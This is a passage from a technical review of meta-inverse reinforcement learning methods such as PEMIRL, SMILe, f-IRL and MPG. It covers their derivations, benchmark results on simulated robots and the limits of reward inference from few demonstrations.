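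The results are better evidence for fast policy adaptation than for reward inference. A policy that can already change lanes in two styles has a large head start on a third, whatever the reward network has learned. Wang and colleagues also report higher total rewards for meta-AIRL, but they calculate reward from the learned classifier, so the totals can't be compared directly between methods. They did not train a new policy from scratch on the adapted reward. Their classifier also uses f(s, a) without separating the reward from a shaping term, so the learned reward could depend on the training simulator's traffic dynamics.

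## Inferring a hidden task variable from one demonstration

MandRIL and meta-AIRL adapt to a new task by changing the weights of the reward network. When tasks differ in only one or two respects, a smaller change may be enough. For example, if the drivers in a city differ mainly in how much they dislike tolls, a single number could describe each driver. A network could estimate that number from a recorded trip, and a reward function shared by all drivers could take it as an extra input.

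In 2019 Yu and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning (PEMIRL). The context variable m is the number, or short list of numbers, that describes the task. Meta-training produces three networks:

- an inference network q(m | τ), which takes a demonstration τ and returns a probability distribution over m
- a reward function f(s, a, m)
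- a policy π(a | s, m)

PEMIRL needs less information about its training data than the earlier methods. MandRIL splits each task's demonstrations into two sets, and meta-AIRL trains on one task at a time, so both need demonstrations grouped by task. PEMIRL learns from a single collection of demonstrations without task labels. It is also not given the frequency of each task or the transition probabilities.

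PEMIRL has to run its policy in the training environment, which *Generalize and Guide* considers unrealistic for many robots. For example, recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms may exist even if nobody can recreate the rooms. PEMIRL needs only one environment, because Yu and colleagues assume that all tasks share states, actions, starting states and dynamics, and differ only in reward.

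### How the reward can end up the same for every task

The obvious approach, adding m as an input to every part of AIRL, could produce a reward that does not depend on m.

Suppose a city has two equally common types of driver. Thrifty drivers take free route A on 90% of trips and toll route C on the other 10%, and hurried drivers do the reverse. Half of all trips go along A. A reward that is equal for A and C predicts this split. If the inference network assigns m at random, the trips with each value of m are also split evenly between the routes. The classifier can't distinguish the learner's trips from the drivers' trips, so training stops with a reward that describes neither type.

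*InfoGAIL* (2017) dealt with the same problem in imitation learning, where GAIL has no incentive to separate the experts in a mixed set of demonstrations. It gave the policy a hidden code as an extra input and added a term to the objective that favours high mutual information between the code and the resulting trajectories. Mutual information measures how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the context variable and a trajectory, it is

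I(m; τ) = E[log p(m | τ) − log p(m)].

If the reward doesn't depend on m, a trip gives no information about m, so both probabilities are ½ and the mutual information is zero. If the reward reproduces each type's own habits, a trip along A makes it 90% likely that the driver is thrifty, and the mutual information is 0.37. The maximum for two equally common types is log 2, or 0.69.

A reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper questioned whether the extra term was necessary. The reviewer argued that a classifier that uses m can distinguish the expert from the learner more easily, so the policy would have to use m as well. This works if the inference network already assigns m sensibly. With random assignments, as in the driver example, m contains no information about the expert's route, so the classifier gains nothing by using it. The reviewer therefore suggested training the inference network by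 backpropagation through the classifier and the policy.

### Deriving the training objective

Let θ stand for the parameters of the reward and ψ for those of the inference network. For each value of m, the reward defines a maximum entropy distribution over trajectories, p_θ(τ | m). Yu and colleagues want two things to hold, and express both with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions are identical:

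- **Matching trajectories.** For each task, the reward should produce the expert's trajectories, so the average of KL(p_E(τ | m) ‖ p_θ(τ | m)) over tasks should be zero. Minimising it is equivalent to fitting maximum entropy IRL by maximum likelihood.
- **Matching inferences.** The inference network should identify the task correctly, so the average of KL(p_θ(m | τ) ‖ q_ψ(m | τ)) over the trajectories that the reward produces should be zero.

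Subject to these conditions, the mutual information should be as high as possible. Turning the conditions into penalties with weights α and β gives a loss to minimise:

−I(m; τ) + α × (trajectory mismatch) + β × (inference mismatch)

Nobody can compute p_θ(m | τ), which appears in both the mutual information and the inference mismatch. But when β = 1, it cancels:

−I(m; τ) + (inference mismatch)
= E[log p(m) − log p_θ(m | τ)] + E[log p_θ(m | τ) − log q_ψ(m | τ)]
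= E[log p(m)] − E[log q_ψ(m | τ)]

The term E[log p(m)] depends only on how common the tasks are, so training can ignore it. Setting α = 1 as well leaves the following objective to maximise:

−(trajectory mismatch) + E[log q_ψ(m | τ)]

To estimate the last term, the information term, the algorithm picks a value of m, generates a trajectory for it and checks how much probability the inference network gives to that value. The estimate is high only if different values of m lead to different behaviour and the network can recognise the difference.

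In their experiments, Yu and colleagues multiplied the information term by 0.1. They describe this as a change to β, but the cancellation requires β = 1, so a factor of 0.1 corresponds to α = 10. The algorithm is the same either way. The size of the factor matters because the information term favours exaggerated differences between tasks. If the two types of driver were known in advance, thrifty drivers, who truly take route A on 90% of trips, would take it on 98% under the reward learned with a factor of 1 and on 92% with a factor of 0.1.

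The derivation treats m as the true task, but during training the algorithm has only the values of m that the inference network assigns. These values could encode any consistent difference in behaviour that the policy can reproduce. For example, if drivers differ more in speed than in their dislike of tolls, m may encode speed.

### What the two lemmas assume

The information term is an average over trajectories from p_θ(τ | m), which the algorithm cannot sample directly. Yu and colleagues prove a lemma that lets the algorithm use the policy's trajectories instead. If the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is optimal for AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), the policy's trajectories follow p_θ(τ | m) exactly.

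The lemma needs deterministic dynamics because the maximum entropy formula overvalues actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 4. An agent that maximises expected reward plus entropy values the action at the average, 2. The formula gives log((e⁰ + e⁴)/2), about 3.3. The same error makes plain maximum entropy IRL misinterpret an expert in a risky environment, and it disappears only when the next state is certain.

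Another lemma gives the gradient of the information term with respect to the reward's parameters. The policy's trajectories are samples, so they don't directly reveal how a change in the reward would make each trajectory more or less likely. The usual maximum entropy gradient supplies this. The log-probability of τ has the gradient G(τ) − E[G(τ′)], where G(τ) is the gradient of the total reward along τ, and τ′ is another trajectory with the same m. The gradient of the information term is therefore

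E[log q_ψ(m | τ) × (G(τ) − E[G(τ′)])].

This is the average over m of the covariance between log q_ψ(m | τ) and G(τ). Each update raises the reward of trajectories from which m is easy to infer and lowers the reward of the others. The estimate is unbiased if the policy is optimal for the current reward, but it rarely is, because AIRL updates the policy in small steps.

The formula also shows how training can get stuck. If the inference network returns the same distribution for every trajectory, log q_ψ(m | τ) is constant for each m and the covariance is zero, so the information term does not make the reward depend on m. As long as the policy behaves the same for every m, its trajectories don't help the inference network learn to infer m.

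Yu and colleagues avoid this starting point by pre-training the inference network with an imitation method called Meta-IL. Meta-IL infers m from a demonstration and trains a policy to reproduce that demonstration. The network can therefore already distinguish behaviours when adversarial training begins.

### Meta-training and meta-test

Each round of meta-training has seven steps:

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations from the unlabelled collection.
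2. Infer a value of m from each demonstration in one batch. These values stand in for samples from the unknown distribution of tasks.
3. Run the policy in the environment, keeping one of the inferred values fixed throughout each run.
4. Update the inference network so that it better recovers the value of m used in each run.
5. Update the reward along the gradient of the information term.
6. Infer m for the other batch of demonstrations, and update the reward as part of AIRL's classifier, which separates these demonstrations from the policy's runs.
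7. Improve the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

The reward function keeps AIRL's split between reward and shaping, and both parts take m as an extra input.

At meta-test, the inference network takes one demonstration of the new task and returns a distribution, from which the algorithm samples a value m̂. The algorithm can then use the existing policy π(a | s, m̂) immediately or, in reward adaptation, train a new policy on the reward f(s, a, m̂). Neither option changes the reward network's weights.

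Drawing a single value discards information about uncertainty. In the driver example, an ideal inference network would assign a 90% probability to "thrifty" for a driver who takes route A. One draw in ten would give "hurried", and the algorithm would train a new policy on the wrong reward without any warning. Averaging the reward over many draws would reduce this risk.

A second demonstration would also help. Using Bayes' rule, the algorithm could multiply the distributions over m inferred from each demonstration and divide by p(m), which it could estimate from the training demonstrations. A reviewer asked whether performance improves with more demonstrations of a test task, but the published experiments use only one.

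### Reusing the policy in the same environment

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated control problems. In Point Maze, a point has to get round a barrier to reach a goal. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to walk forward or backward. In Sweeper, a robot arm sweeps an object to a goal, and in Sawyer Pusher, a different arm pushes a mug. Ant has only two tasks, while the other problems have 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, each with its own goal position.

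They compared PEMIRL with Meta-IL, with ordinary AIRL trained on all the demonstrations together, and with Meta-InfoGAIL, which adds adversarial training in the style of *InfoGAIL* to Meta-IL. Each method except AIRL inferred m from one demonstration and then used its existing policy. The table gives average returns over five runs:

| Method | Point Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
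| Random policy | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |
| AIRL | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |

AIRL does badly because it learns one average behaviour for all tasks. Among the methods that infer m, PEMIRL is clearly ahead only on Sweeper. It is slightly behind Meta-IL on Point Maze and behind Meta-InfoGAIL on Ant, so learning a reward brings no consistent advantage when the environment stays the same and only a policy is needed.

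The test tasks also required little generalisation. In Ant, the demonstration only has to show which of two familiar directions the robot should walk in. A reviewer suspected that the test goals in the other problems were close to training goals, and the size of the maze supports this. One version of the maze measures 60 by 100 centimetres, so if 100 training goals were scattered at random over it, a new goal would be about 4 centimetres from the nearest one on average.

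### Retraining after the dynamics change

To test whether a reward transfers better than a policy, Yu and colleagues changed two of the environments after the demonstration. They moved the maze's barrier from the left to the right, so the demonstrated path no longer worked. They also disabled and shortened the ant's two front legs, which forced it to walk differently.

| | Shifted barrier | Disabled ant |
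|---|---|---|
| **Existing policy** | | |
| Meta-IL | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| **New policy trained on the learned reward** | | |
| AIRL | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| **Expert** | −5.37 | 331.17 |

All the existing policies failed, including PEMIRL's own. Videos on Yu and colleagues' project page show the Meta-IL policy getting stuck at the barrier in its new position. But a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward reached the goal and closed 84% of the gap between PEMIRL's old policy and the expert.

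The new policies practiced for millions of steps in the changed environment, while the old ones had no practice there. But practice alone doesn't explain the result, because new policies trained with Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier as the reward did no better in the maze than its old policy. Like GAIL's classifier, Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier gives almost no information once the learner matches the expert.

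The disabled ant reached only 46% of the expert's return. Fu and colleagues got 41% in their own disabled-ant test of AIRL, which had a single task. Inferring the direction from one demonstration therefore seems to have reduced performance only slightly, though the experiments were not identical. The result shows that the reward can transfer to a changed body, but it provides little evidence about inferring an unfamiliar reward, because Ant has only two directions.

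One reviewer considered the baselines in these comparisons weak because none was properly equipped to handle changed dynamics. The other pointed out that only the goal had varied during training, and expected that a policy trained with the barrier in many positions would have adapted better. That would be a fairer test, but the demonstration comes from before the change, so the context variable m doesn't contain the barrier's new position. The policy would still have to observe the barrier or find it by trial and error.

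Another useful baseline would have been a simple hand-written rule that rewards the agent for approaching the last position in the demonstration. In the maze, the true reward is mostly the negative distance to the goal, and a successful demonstration ends at the goal, so this rule should recover most of the reward from one demonstration with no meta-training. PEMIRL had to learn this relationship from unlabelled data, which is harder, but the maze does not test whether it can infer rewards that no simple rule could recover.

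### The cost of a new policy

Inferring m takes a single pass through a network, so PEMIRL avoids the repeated planning that makes MandRIL slow to adapt. But reward adaptation still requires training a policy from scratch. A reviewer complained that the submitted version did not discuss how much data this takes. The published version gives the number of simulation steps:

| | Shifted barrier | Disabled ant |
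|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 4 million | 15 million |
| Training on PEMIRL's reward | 5.4 million | 18 million |

The inferred reward increased the number of steps by 35% in the maze and 20% for the ant. These increases are modest, given how often new policies fail to learn from AIRL's rewards. However, the ant's new policy ended with less than half the expert's return, so the two step counts for the ant do not correspond to the same performance.

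Meta-training took about 32 million steps in the maze and 13.8 million for the ant, so learning one new policy for the disabled ant took more simulation than PEMIRL used for all of meta-training. The method needs only one demonstration, but it also needs very long practice in a simulator or on a robot.

### What happens without the information term

Further experiments in the shifted maze varied parts of the method:

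| Version of PEMIRL | Return |
|---|---|
| Context variable with 1 number | −10.58 ± 1.27 |
| Context variable with 3 numbers | −14.13 ± 1.21 |
| Context variable with 5 numbers | −15.41 ± 1.40 |
| No information term | −39.24 ± 3.48 |

Without the information term, the reward produced a new policy whose return was about 10 points lower than that of old policies stuck at the barrier. This result doesn't answer the reviewer's question of whether another way of training the inference network would work. In the printed algorithm, only the information term updates that network, so removing the term leaves the network as it was after pre-training. The reviewer's alternative would keep training it through the classifier and the policy.

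The size of the context variable mattered much less. Yu and colleagues say the true number of dimensions is three, but a one-dimensional variable worked best. Perhaps one dimension captures most of the variation between goals in this maze, or perhaps a smaller variable is easier to learn.

The standard version with three numbers scored −14.13 in these experiments but −9.04 in the main comparison. Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is about four times the standard deviation of either result. PEMIRL beats the baselines by a wide margin with either score, but it closes only 63% of the gap to the expert with the lower score, compared with 84% with the higher one.

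Yu and colleagues also added random noise to the point's movements, which breaks the assumption of deterministic dynamics. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 centimetre in a maze 60 centimetres wide. PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL −30.58, so PEMIRL can tolerate mild randomness. An environment where the same action sometimes leads to a very different outcome would be a harder test.

The instructions with Yu and colleagues' code cover only the maze experiments, so the ant and robot arm results are harder to reproduce.

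### Large populations with different goals

A taxi driver's earnings depend on where the other drivers go. A mean field game simplifies such problems by replacing the other agents with their distribution over states, called the mean field. In equilibrium, the agents' best response to this distribution reproduces it.

IRL methods for mean field games usually assume that all agents have the same reward. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, first published in March 2024, drops this assumption by adding PEMIRL's context variable. The variable applies to a whole game rather than to an individual agent, so each value defines an ordinary mean field game, and existing results about when an equilibrium exists and is unique still apply.

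The new difficulty is that the reward depends on the mean field, and each value of m has its own. The demonstrations are mixed, so the algorithm can't simply count how many agents of one type are in each state. Instead, it weights each demonstration by the probability that the inference network gives to m:

estimated share in state s at time t = E[q(m | τ) × 1 if τ is in s at time t, otherwise 0]

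As printed, these shares add up to p(m) instead of 1. With two equally common types, the estimated density of each would be half the true value. Dividing by p(m) corrects this. The estimate depends on the inference network, so updating that network also changes the reward's input. The algorithm needs an extra gradient term to account for this change.

The method was tested on simulated models of virus infection, malware spread and investment in product quality. Over ten runs, it learned policies close to the experts', while those learned by two earlier mean field methods were much further away. Neither earlier method can represent more than one reward, so the comparison mainly confirms that mixed data need a context variable. This variable takes a fixed set of values, so these tests, like the Ant test, do not require the method to infer a new kind of reward.

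The paper also applies the method to taxi pricing in part of Queens, New York, using one month of passenger records. It divides the area into a 10×10 grid and simulates 120 steps of five minutes each. The context variable has two values, intended to represent drivers' preferences, for example about trip length. The comparison is with the optimal policy of an earlier economic model of the same market, under different upper limits on the price that passengers will accept:

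| Price limit in the model | Passengers served | Average profit | Extra fare per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.4% | +2.8% | $0.13 |
| 10 | −0.5% | +2.3% | $0.11 |
| 15 | −0.6% | +3.4% | $0.16 |
| 20 | −0.7% | +3.1% | $0.14 |

Most of the lost passengers wanted short trips. The gains come from a simulation, and *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* calculates profit for both policies with its own context-dependent profit function. A policy optimised for that function should score better on it than a policy optimised for something else. The results therefore don't show that the method inferred real drivers' preferences correctly.

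The model also doesn't fit this application well. Drivers of both types compete for the same passengers, but in the model each type's reward depends only on the density of its own drivers. Giving each type its own game keeps the theory simple but ignores competition between types.

### Adding a variable for skills

A context variable stays the same for a whole episode, but long tasks often consist of several stages. A kitchen robot may have to open the microwave, move the kettle and then turn on a burner. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a variable z that can change at every step and indicates which skill the robot is using. The robot can then learn the same skill from demonstrations of different tasks.

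The policy has two levels. At each step, the upper level chooses a skill based on the state, the previous skill and the task. The lower level then chooses an action based on the state, the new skill and the task. To apply AIRL, Chen and colleagues treat the previous skill as part of the state and the new skill as part of the action.

Training uses PEMIRL's mutual information term for the task variable and adds a directed information term for the skills. Directed information measures how much the trajectory up to each moment reveals about the current skill, given the earlier skills. It leaves out later events because they could not have influenced the choice of skill. Since the demonstrations have no labels, the algorithm uses its inference networks to guess the task and skills in each one, updates all the networks as if the guesses were correct, and repeats.

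The tests consisted of three simulated locomotion problems and a simulated kitchen. HalfCheetah had to reach half its target speed, stop, and then reach the full target speed. Walker had to reach fixed speeds in stages, but its mass differed between tasks. Ant had to reach a goal through intermediate points. In the kitchen, each task consisted of four subtasks in a set order, and the demonstrations came from people. The table compares the full method with versions that lack one component:

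| | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 293 | 358 | 1,531 | 353 |
| GAIL instead of AIRL | 211 | 269 | 1,065 | 212 |
| No task variable | 127 | 225 | 534 | 84 |
| Expert | 377 | 400 | 1,593 | 400 |

Removing the task variable reduced the return by 37% to 76%. Without it, a single policy has to handle every task, and the loss was largest in the kitchen, where the order of the subtasks changes completely. In the Walker tasks, where only the robot's mass varied, a policy that received the task variable reached 89% of the expert's return without retraining. This result is relevant to the reviewer's suggestion that PEMIRL should also train on different dynamics.

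The full method also did better than PEMIRL on all four problems, by the most on Ant and in the kitchen. However, Chen and colleagues supplied the task variable at test time instead of inferring it from a demonstration. The comparison therefore shows that skills improve a policy that is given its task, but not that they make it easier to infer a reward from one demonstration. Chen and colleagues also did not train new policies on the learned reward.

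Chen and colleagues tested whether the skills transfer to new environments. The method learned four skills, one for each direction of movement, from demonstrations of a point moving to 100 different goals. The researchers then used these skills as the starting point for learning in two new mazes, where training was much faster than with methods that started from scratch. The mazes supplied their own positive reward for reaching the goal, so this experiment transferred parts of a policy and did not depend on the inferred reward.

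Chen and colleagues name complexity as the main limitation. The method trains five networks together, and they had to tune how often each one is updated. They updated the policy three times and the inference networks ten times for every update of the classifier, and used the same settings for all their tasks.

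## Reward models that take demonstrations as input

PEMIRL learns from demonstrations without task labels. If the demonstrations are already grouped by task, a simpler design is a single network that takes a demonstration and a state-action pair and estimates how well the pair fits the demonstrated task. The network learns to interpret demonstrations during meta-training, so its weights can stay fixed for a new task.

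### A classifier that reads the demonstration

*SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) is an adversarial method whose classifier, D(s, a, C), takes a state, an action and a context C of one or more demonstrations of the task. An encoder inside the classifier turns the demonstrations into a list of numbers, which the policy takes as an extra input.

Only the classifier trains the encoder. The classifier compares expert behaviour with the learner's, which gives direct evidence about which features of a demonstration matter. Training the encoder through the policy would give only indirect evidence, through rewards.

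Each round of meta-training has four steps:

1. Sample several training tasks and a context for each.
2. Run the policy in each task's environment with the encoded context, and add the trajectory to a store of past runs for that task.
3. Update the classifier so that D rises on the expert's state-action pairs and falls on pairs from the store.
4. Update the policy by soft actor-critic, using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

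Steps 3 and 4 alternate several times before the policy runs again. Reusing stored runs saves a lot of simulation, because GAIL and AIRL need new trajectories after every policy update, and here they would need them for many tasks. But it also means the classifier compares the expert with a mixture of old and new policies. An exact method would reweight the old data to correct for this. Ghasemipour and colleagues left out the weights because earlier work had found them unnecessary in practice.

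At meta-test, the encoder processes the new demonstrations once and the policy starts acting.

The task labels serve the same purpose as PEMIRL's information term. In the city example, thrifty drivers use free route A on 90% of trips and toll route C on the rest, and equally common hurried drivers do the reverse. If the context is one trip along A, the driver is thrifty with probability 90%, so another trip by the same driver goes along A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A learner that ignores the context takes A on half of its trips. The classifier can detect the difference because the task labels show that both trips came from the same driver.

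In this example, the policy should learn to take A 82% of the time when the demonstration is ambiguous, which neither type of driver does. Ghasemipour and colleagues define the objective so that the policy matches the experts of all tasks that fit the context, in proportion to each task's probability.

### Why the classifier's reward vanishes

Suppose a state-action pair turns up with frequency p in the expert's data and q in the learner's. The classifier maximises

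p log D + q log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives D = p/(p + q). The policy's reward is therefore

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p/q).

This reward measures how the learner's behaviour differs from the expert's, and it changes whenever the learner does. For the driver who took A in the context, a fully trained classifier gives these rewards:

| Learner's share of trips along A | Reward of A | Reward of C |
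|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | −1.02 |
| 70% | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 82% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.15 | 1.28 |

During training, the rewards push the learner towards 82% from either side, as they should. At 82%, D is ½ and the reward is zero for both routes, so that classifier would not train a new policy to prefer either one. Stopping training while the learner was at 95% would be worse, because a new policy would learn to take the toll road.

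AIRL avoids this because its classifier, unlike SMILe's, contains a function f that has to equal log p. That value is −0.20 for A and −1.71 for C, however the learner behaves.

Some signal may remain because of the stored runs. If the learner has reached 82% but its past trips average 70%, the classifier still gives the rewards in the second row, which favour A. The strength of this signal depends on how training went as well as on the task. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested only the policies trained alongside the classifier, and say that adversarial methods which recover only a policy are more accurately called imitation learning. SMILe is therefore better understood as a way to get a policy from a few demonstrations than as a way to get a reward for later use.

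Using a classifier during training does not always cause this problem. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) keeps the reward in a separate network and uses the classifier only to estimate the ratio p/q for each state. The gradient for the reward is a covariance, taken over the learner's trajectories, between a function of these ratios and the gradient of the total reward. When every ratio is one, the function is constant and the covariance is zero, so the reward stops changing but does not disappear.

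New policies trained from scratch on these rewards reached between 82% and 102% of the expert's return on four simulated robots, with one demonstration per robot. In the same test on HalfCheetah, a policy trained on AIRL's reward reached −3% of the expert's return. However, AIRL's original policy had reached only 19%, so its reward may have been poor from the start. Each experiment used a single task with a fixed goal.

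### SMILe on simulated robots

In the first test, HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed. The 31 training speeds were spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 3, and the 30 test speeds lay halfway between them. The main baseline was a policy with the same encoder, trained by behavioural cloning. The table gives the average difference between the target and actual speeds. "Thinned" demonstrations keep only every 20th of 1,000 steps.

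| Demonstrations per training task | Behavioural cloning | SMILe | SMILe without expert actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, thinned | 0.931 | 0.181 | 0.186 |
| 16, thinned | 0.643 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| 64, thinned | 0.468 | 0.102 | 0.121 |
| 64, complete | 0.340 | 0.118 | 0.138 |

With four thinned demonstrations, or about 200 recorded steps per task, SMILe was more accurate than behavioural cloning with 64,000. SMILe could also practise in the training environments, which cloning cannot do. The last column shows that the expert's actions were hardly needed. The version tested there classifies pairs of successive states, so it could in principle learn from recordings that don't include the expert's actions.

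The cloning baseline was very weak. A robot that ignored the demonstration and always ran at 1.5 would have an average error of 0.75, which is better than cloning with four demonstrations. The task also required little generalisation. A learner that identified the nearest training speed and copied it exactly would have an error of 0.05, less than half of SMILe's best result. One NeurIPS reviewer of *SMILe* (2019) made both complaints, summed up the method as "AIRL with conditioning", and asked for test tasks outside the training range. Another wanted a comparison with other meta-IRL methods.

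A stronger baseline, Meta-DAgger, lets the learner act and then collects an expert's action for each state the learner reached. With 64 complete demonstrations, Meta-DAgger had an error of 0.082 and beat SMILe, but it needs an expert who is available throughout training.

In the second test, the four-legged Ant had to walk to a point on a circle of radius 2 after one demonstration. The 16 test points again lay midway between training points, about 0.2 from the nearest. SMILe came close to most of them and did about as well as Meta-DAgger, while cloning barely got near most of them.

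In one of the other two tests, Ghasemipour and colleagues kept Walker's goal the same and changed its dynamics. The policy had to infer from one demonstration what kind of body it was controlling. There were 50 training bodies and 25 test bodies. Some were much harder to control than others, so the score in the last column is scaled so that 0 is the performance of an ordinary policy trained on the unmodified Walker and 1 is the performance of an expert trained on the test body.

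| Method | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,290 | −0.40 |
| Meta-DAgger | 2,404 | 0.28 |
| SMILe | 3,107 | 0.71 |
| SMILe without expert actions | 3,159 | 0.74 |

SMILe clearly beat Meta-DAgger here. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that slightly wrong actions make a walker fall over, and that an objective comparing states as well as actions penalises falling directly. The result is impressive as policy adaptation, but it involves no reward inference, because every task had the same goal.

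The last test required information from several demonstrations. Ant was given two points in four dimensions and had to walk to one of two places, depending on which side of an unknown boundary the first point lay. Each demonstration showed the right answer for one pair of points, and the context held one to eight demonstrations. SMILe chose correctly 68% of the time, Meta-DAgger 67% and cloning 50%, which is chance. Cloning had learned to walk to the two places but not to choose between them. A reviewer suggested comparing SMILe with an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same few examples. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how close 68% is to the best possible result.

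### Adding a distance to the expert's states

SMILe requires practice in every training environment. *Generalize and Guide* assumes that the learner has recordings from other tasks but can practise only in the new one. Its method, MPG, learns a two-part reward during that practice.

The first part is a classifier d(τ, s, a) that should output a high value when the state-action pair (s, a) comes from an expert doing the task demonstrated in τ. The negative examples are pairs from experts doing other tasks and all pairs from the learner. The printed loss doesn't quite train this classifier, because it adds log(1 − d) for matching pairs to log d for all others. Minimising this sum pushes d towards extreme values with no lower bound on the loss, and maximising it reverses the labels. The usual loss, −log d for matching pairs and −log(1 − d) for the rest, would fit the paper's description of binary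 classification.

With that loss and equal weights, the classifier's best output is

d = p / (p + q + o),

where o is how often experts in the other tasks produce the pair. When the learner matches the expert, q equals p. A pair that never occurs in other tasks then gets ½, and a pair that is equally common in other tasks gets ⅓. So the examples from other tasks keep this classifier from becoming completely flat, unlike SMILe's. It still says little about states that neither the expert nor the learner visits.

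The second part estimates how many steps the agent needs to get back to a state from the new task's demonstrations. Call this distance g(s). Training pushes g up on every state the learner visits, subject to two constraints:

- g(s) = 0 in the expert's states
- g(s_t) ≤ g(s_{t+1}) + ζ for every step the learner has taken

Under the second constraint, a state can be at most one step further away than the state that follows it. Maximizing g under the constraints gives ζ times the length of the shortest known path back. The paper compares this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get.

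The complete reward is

d(τ, s_t, a_t) + λ (g(s_t) − g(s_{t+1})).

In the experiments, ζ was 0.001 and λ was 100, so the robot earns 0.1 for each step back towards the expert's states. The penalty for a mistake can be much larger. If the robot drops a block and needs 50 steps to pick it up again, the distance rises by 0.05 and the penalty is 5.

Summed over an episode without discounting, the second part equals λ(g(s₀) − g(s_T)), because the intermediate terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. It therefore rewards the agent for ending near an expert state but not for finishing the task, since every state in a demonstration, including the first, has distance zero. The reward for finishing has to come from the classifier. MPG also uses the classifier to extend the set of expert states, adding a learner's state when the classifier's output for it exceeds 0.8 or 0.9, depending on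 the environment.

### Nine tasks and a fixed budget

The experiments covered a maze, block stacking, and seven tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pulling a lever. Each new task had 2 to 25 demonstrations, while the other tasks had 200 each. "Few-shot" therefore describes only the new task, since the arm's prior came from 2,000 demonstrations of ten other tasks. Starting positions varied between episodes, and in the arm tasks the table also moved and distracting objects appeared.

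The table gives average success rates for MPG and seven of the nine baselines. The remaining two, both forms of behavioural cloning, averaged less than 40.7%.

| Method | How it learns | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MPG | Classifier plus distance | 81.2% |
| Demonstration-conditioned cloning | Copies actions, with a demonstration as input | 40.7% |
| GAIL | Unstructured classifier | 35.9% |
| Multi-task AIRL | Classifier that reads a demonstration | 26.1% |
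| GoalPro | Progress along the expert's path | 19.0% |
| DVD | Classifier trained in advance and then frozen | 14.6% |
| SQIL | Reward of 1 for demonstrated steps, 0 for others | 14.4% |
| PEMIRL | Hidden task variable | 11.0% |

The baseline with the best average performance does not learn a reward. *Generalize and Guide* presents this as a sign that inferring a reliable reward from little data is harder than learning a policy directly.

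Two of the baselines help to explain MPG's success. Multi-task AIRL uses the same classifier architecture as MPG and the same kinds of matching and mismatched examples, but it has no distance term, and it averaged 55 points less than MPG. DVD's classifier is not trained on the learner's behaviour, and the policy found ways to get high scores without doing the task. A classifier that keeps training against the learner is harder to exploit, but its reward depends on that learner. MPG has this limitation too, and *Generalize and Guide* acknowledges that its finished reward cannot be used to train a new policy from scratch. MPG therefore cannot do reward adaptation.

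Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the maze, where the layout never changes, GoalPro reached 96.0% and MPG 94.1%. On the door-lock task, MPG reached 57.6% and demonstration-conditioned cloning 52.0%, but MPG's 95% confidence interval was ±31.8 points over five runs, so its lead may be due to chance. MPG's advantage was much clearer on the drawer-opening task, where it reached 94.1% and the best baseline 66.4%.

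PEMIRL's 11.0% is weak evidence of how well it infers rewards, because meta-training is at a disadvantage when the amount of training is fixed and there is only one new task. If PEMIRL divided its training equally among the arm task being tested and ten others, the arm task got one eleventh of it. If meta-training uses as much simulation as ten ordinary training runs, for example, it can't save any simulation before the eleventh new task.

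PEMIRL had other disadvantages. It was the only method that did not start from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, because cloning cannot supply its context variable. Yu and colleagues' original version did use imitation to pre-train its inference network, so some form of pre-training should have been possible. PEMIRL also assumes that all tasks have the same dynamics, which the robot-arm tasks do not. It still scored 34.2% on opening a drawer, more than GAIL or multi-task AIRL.

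In block stacking, MPG's success rose when the number of other training tasks increased from two to four, then levelled off between four and eight. In lever pulling, adding tasks made almost no difference. Removing the other tasks reduced performance in most environments to about the level of the distance term alone, so data from those tasks mattered mainly through the classifier.

More demonstrations of the new task also helped. With only five, MPG reached about 80% on pressing a button. With 200, it averaged 85% over five tasks, compared with 70% for representative baselines. The prior helps most when demonstrations are scarce, as it did for MandRIL.

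### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

MPG and SMILe both try to match the demonstrator. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead treat behaviour as evidence about a goal, which the person may be pursuing badly or only pointing at. Behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how their wants lead to actions, because the same behaviour can fit different goals under different assumptions about people's mistakes. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore use training tasks with known rewards.

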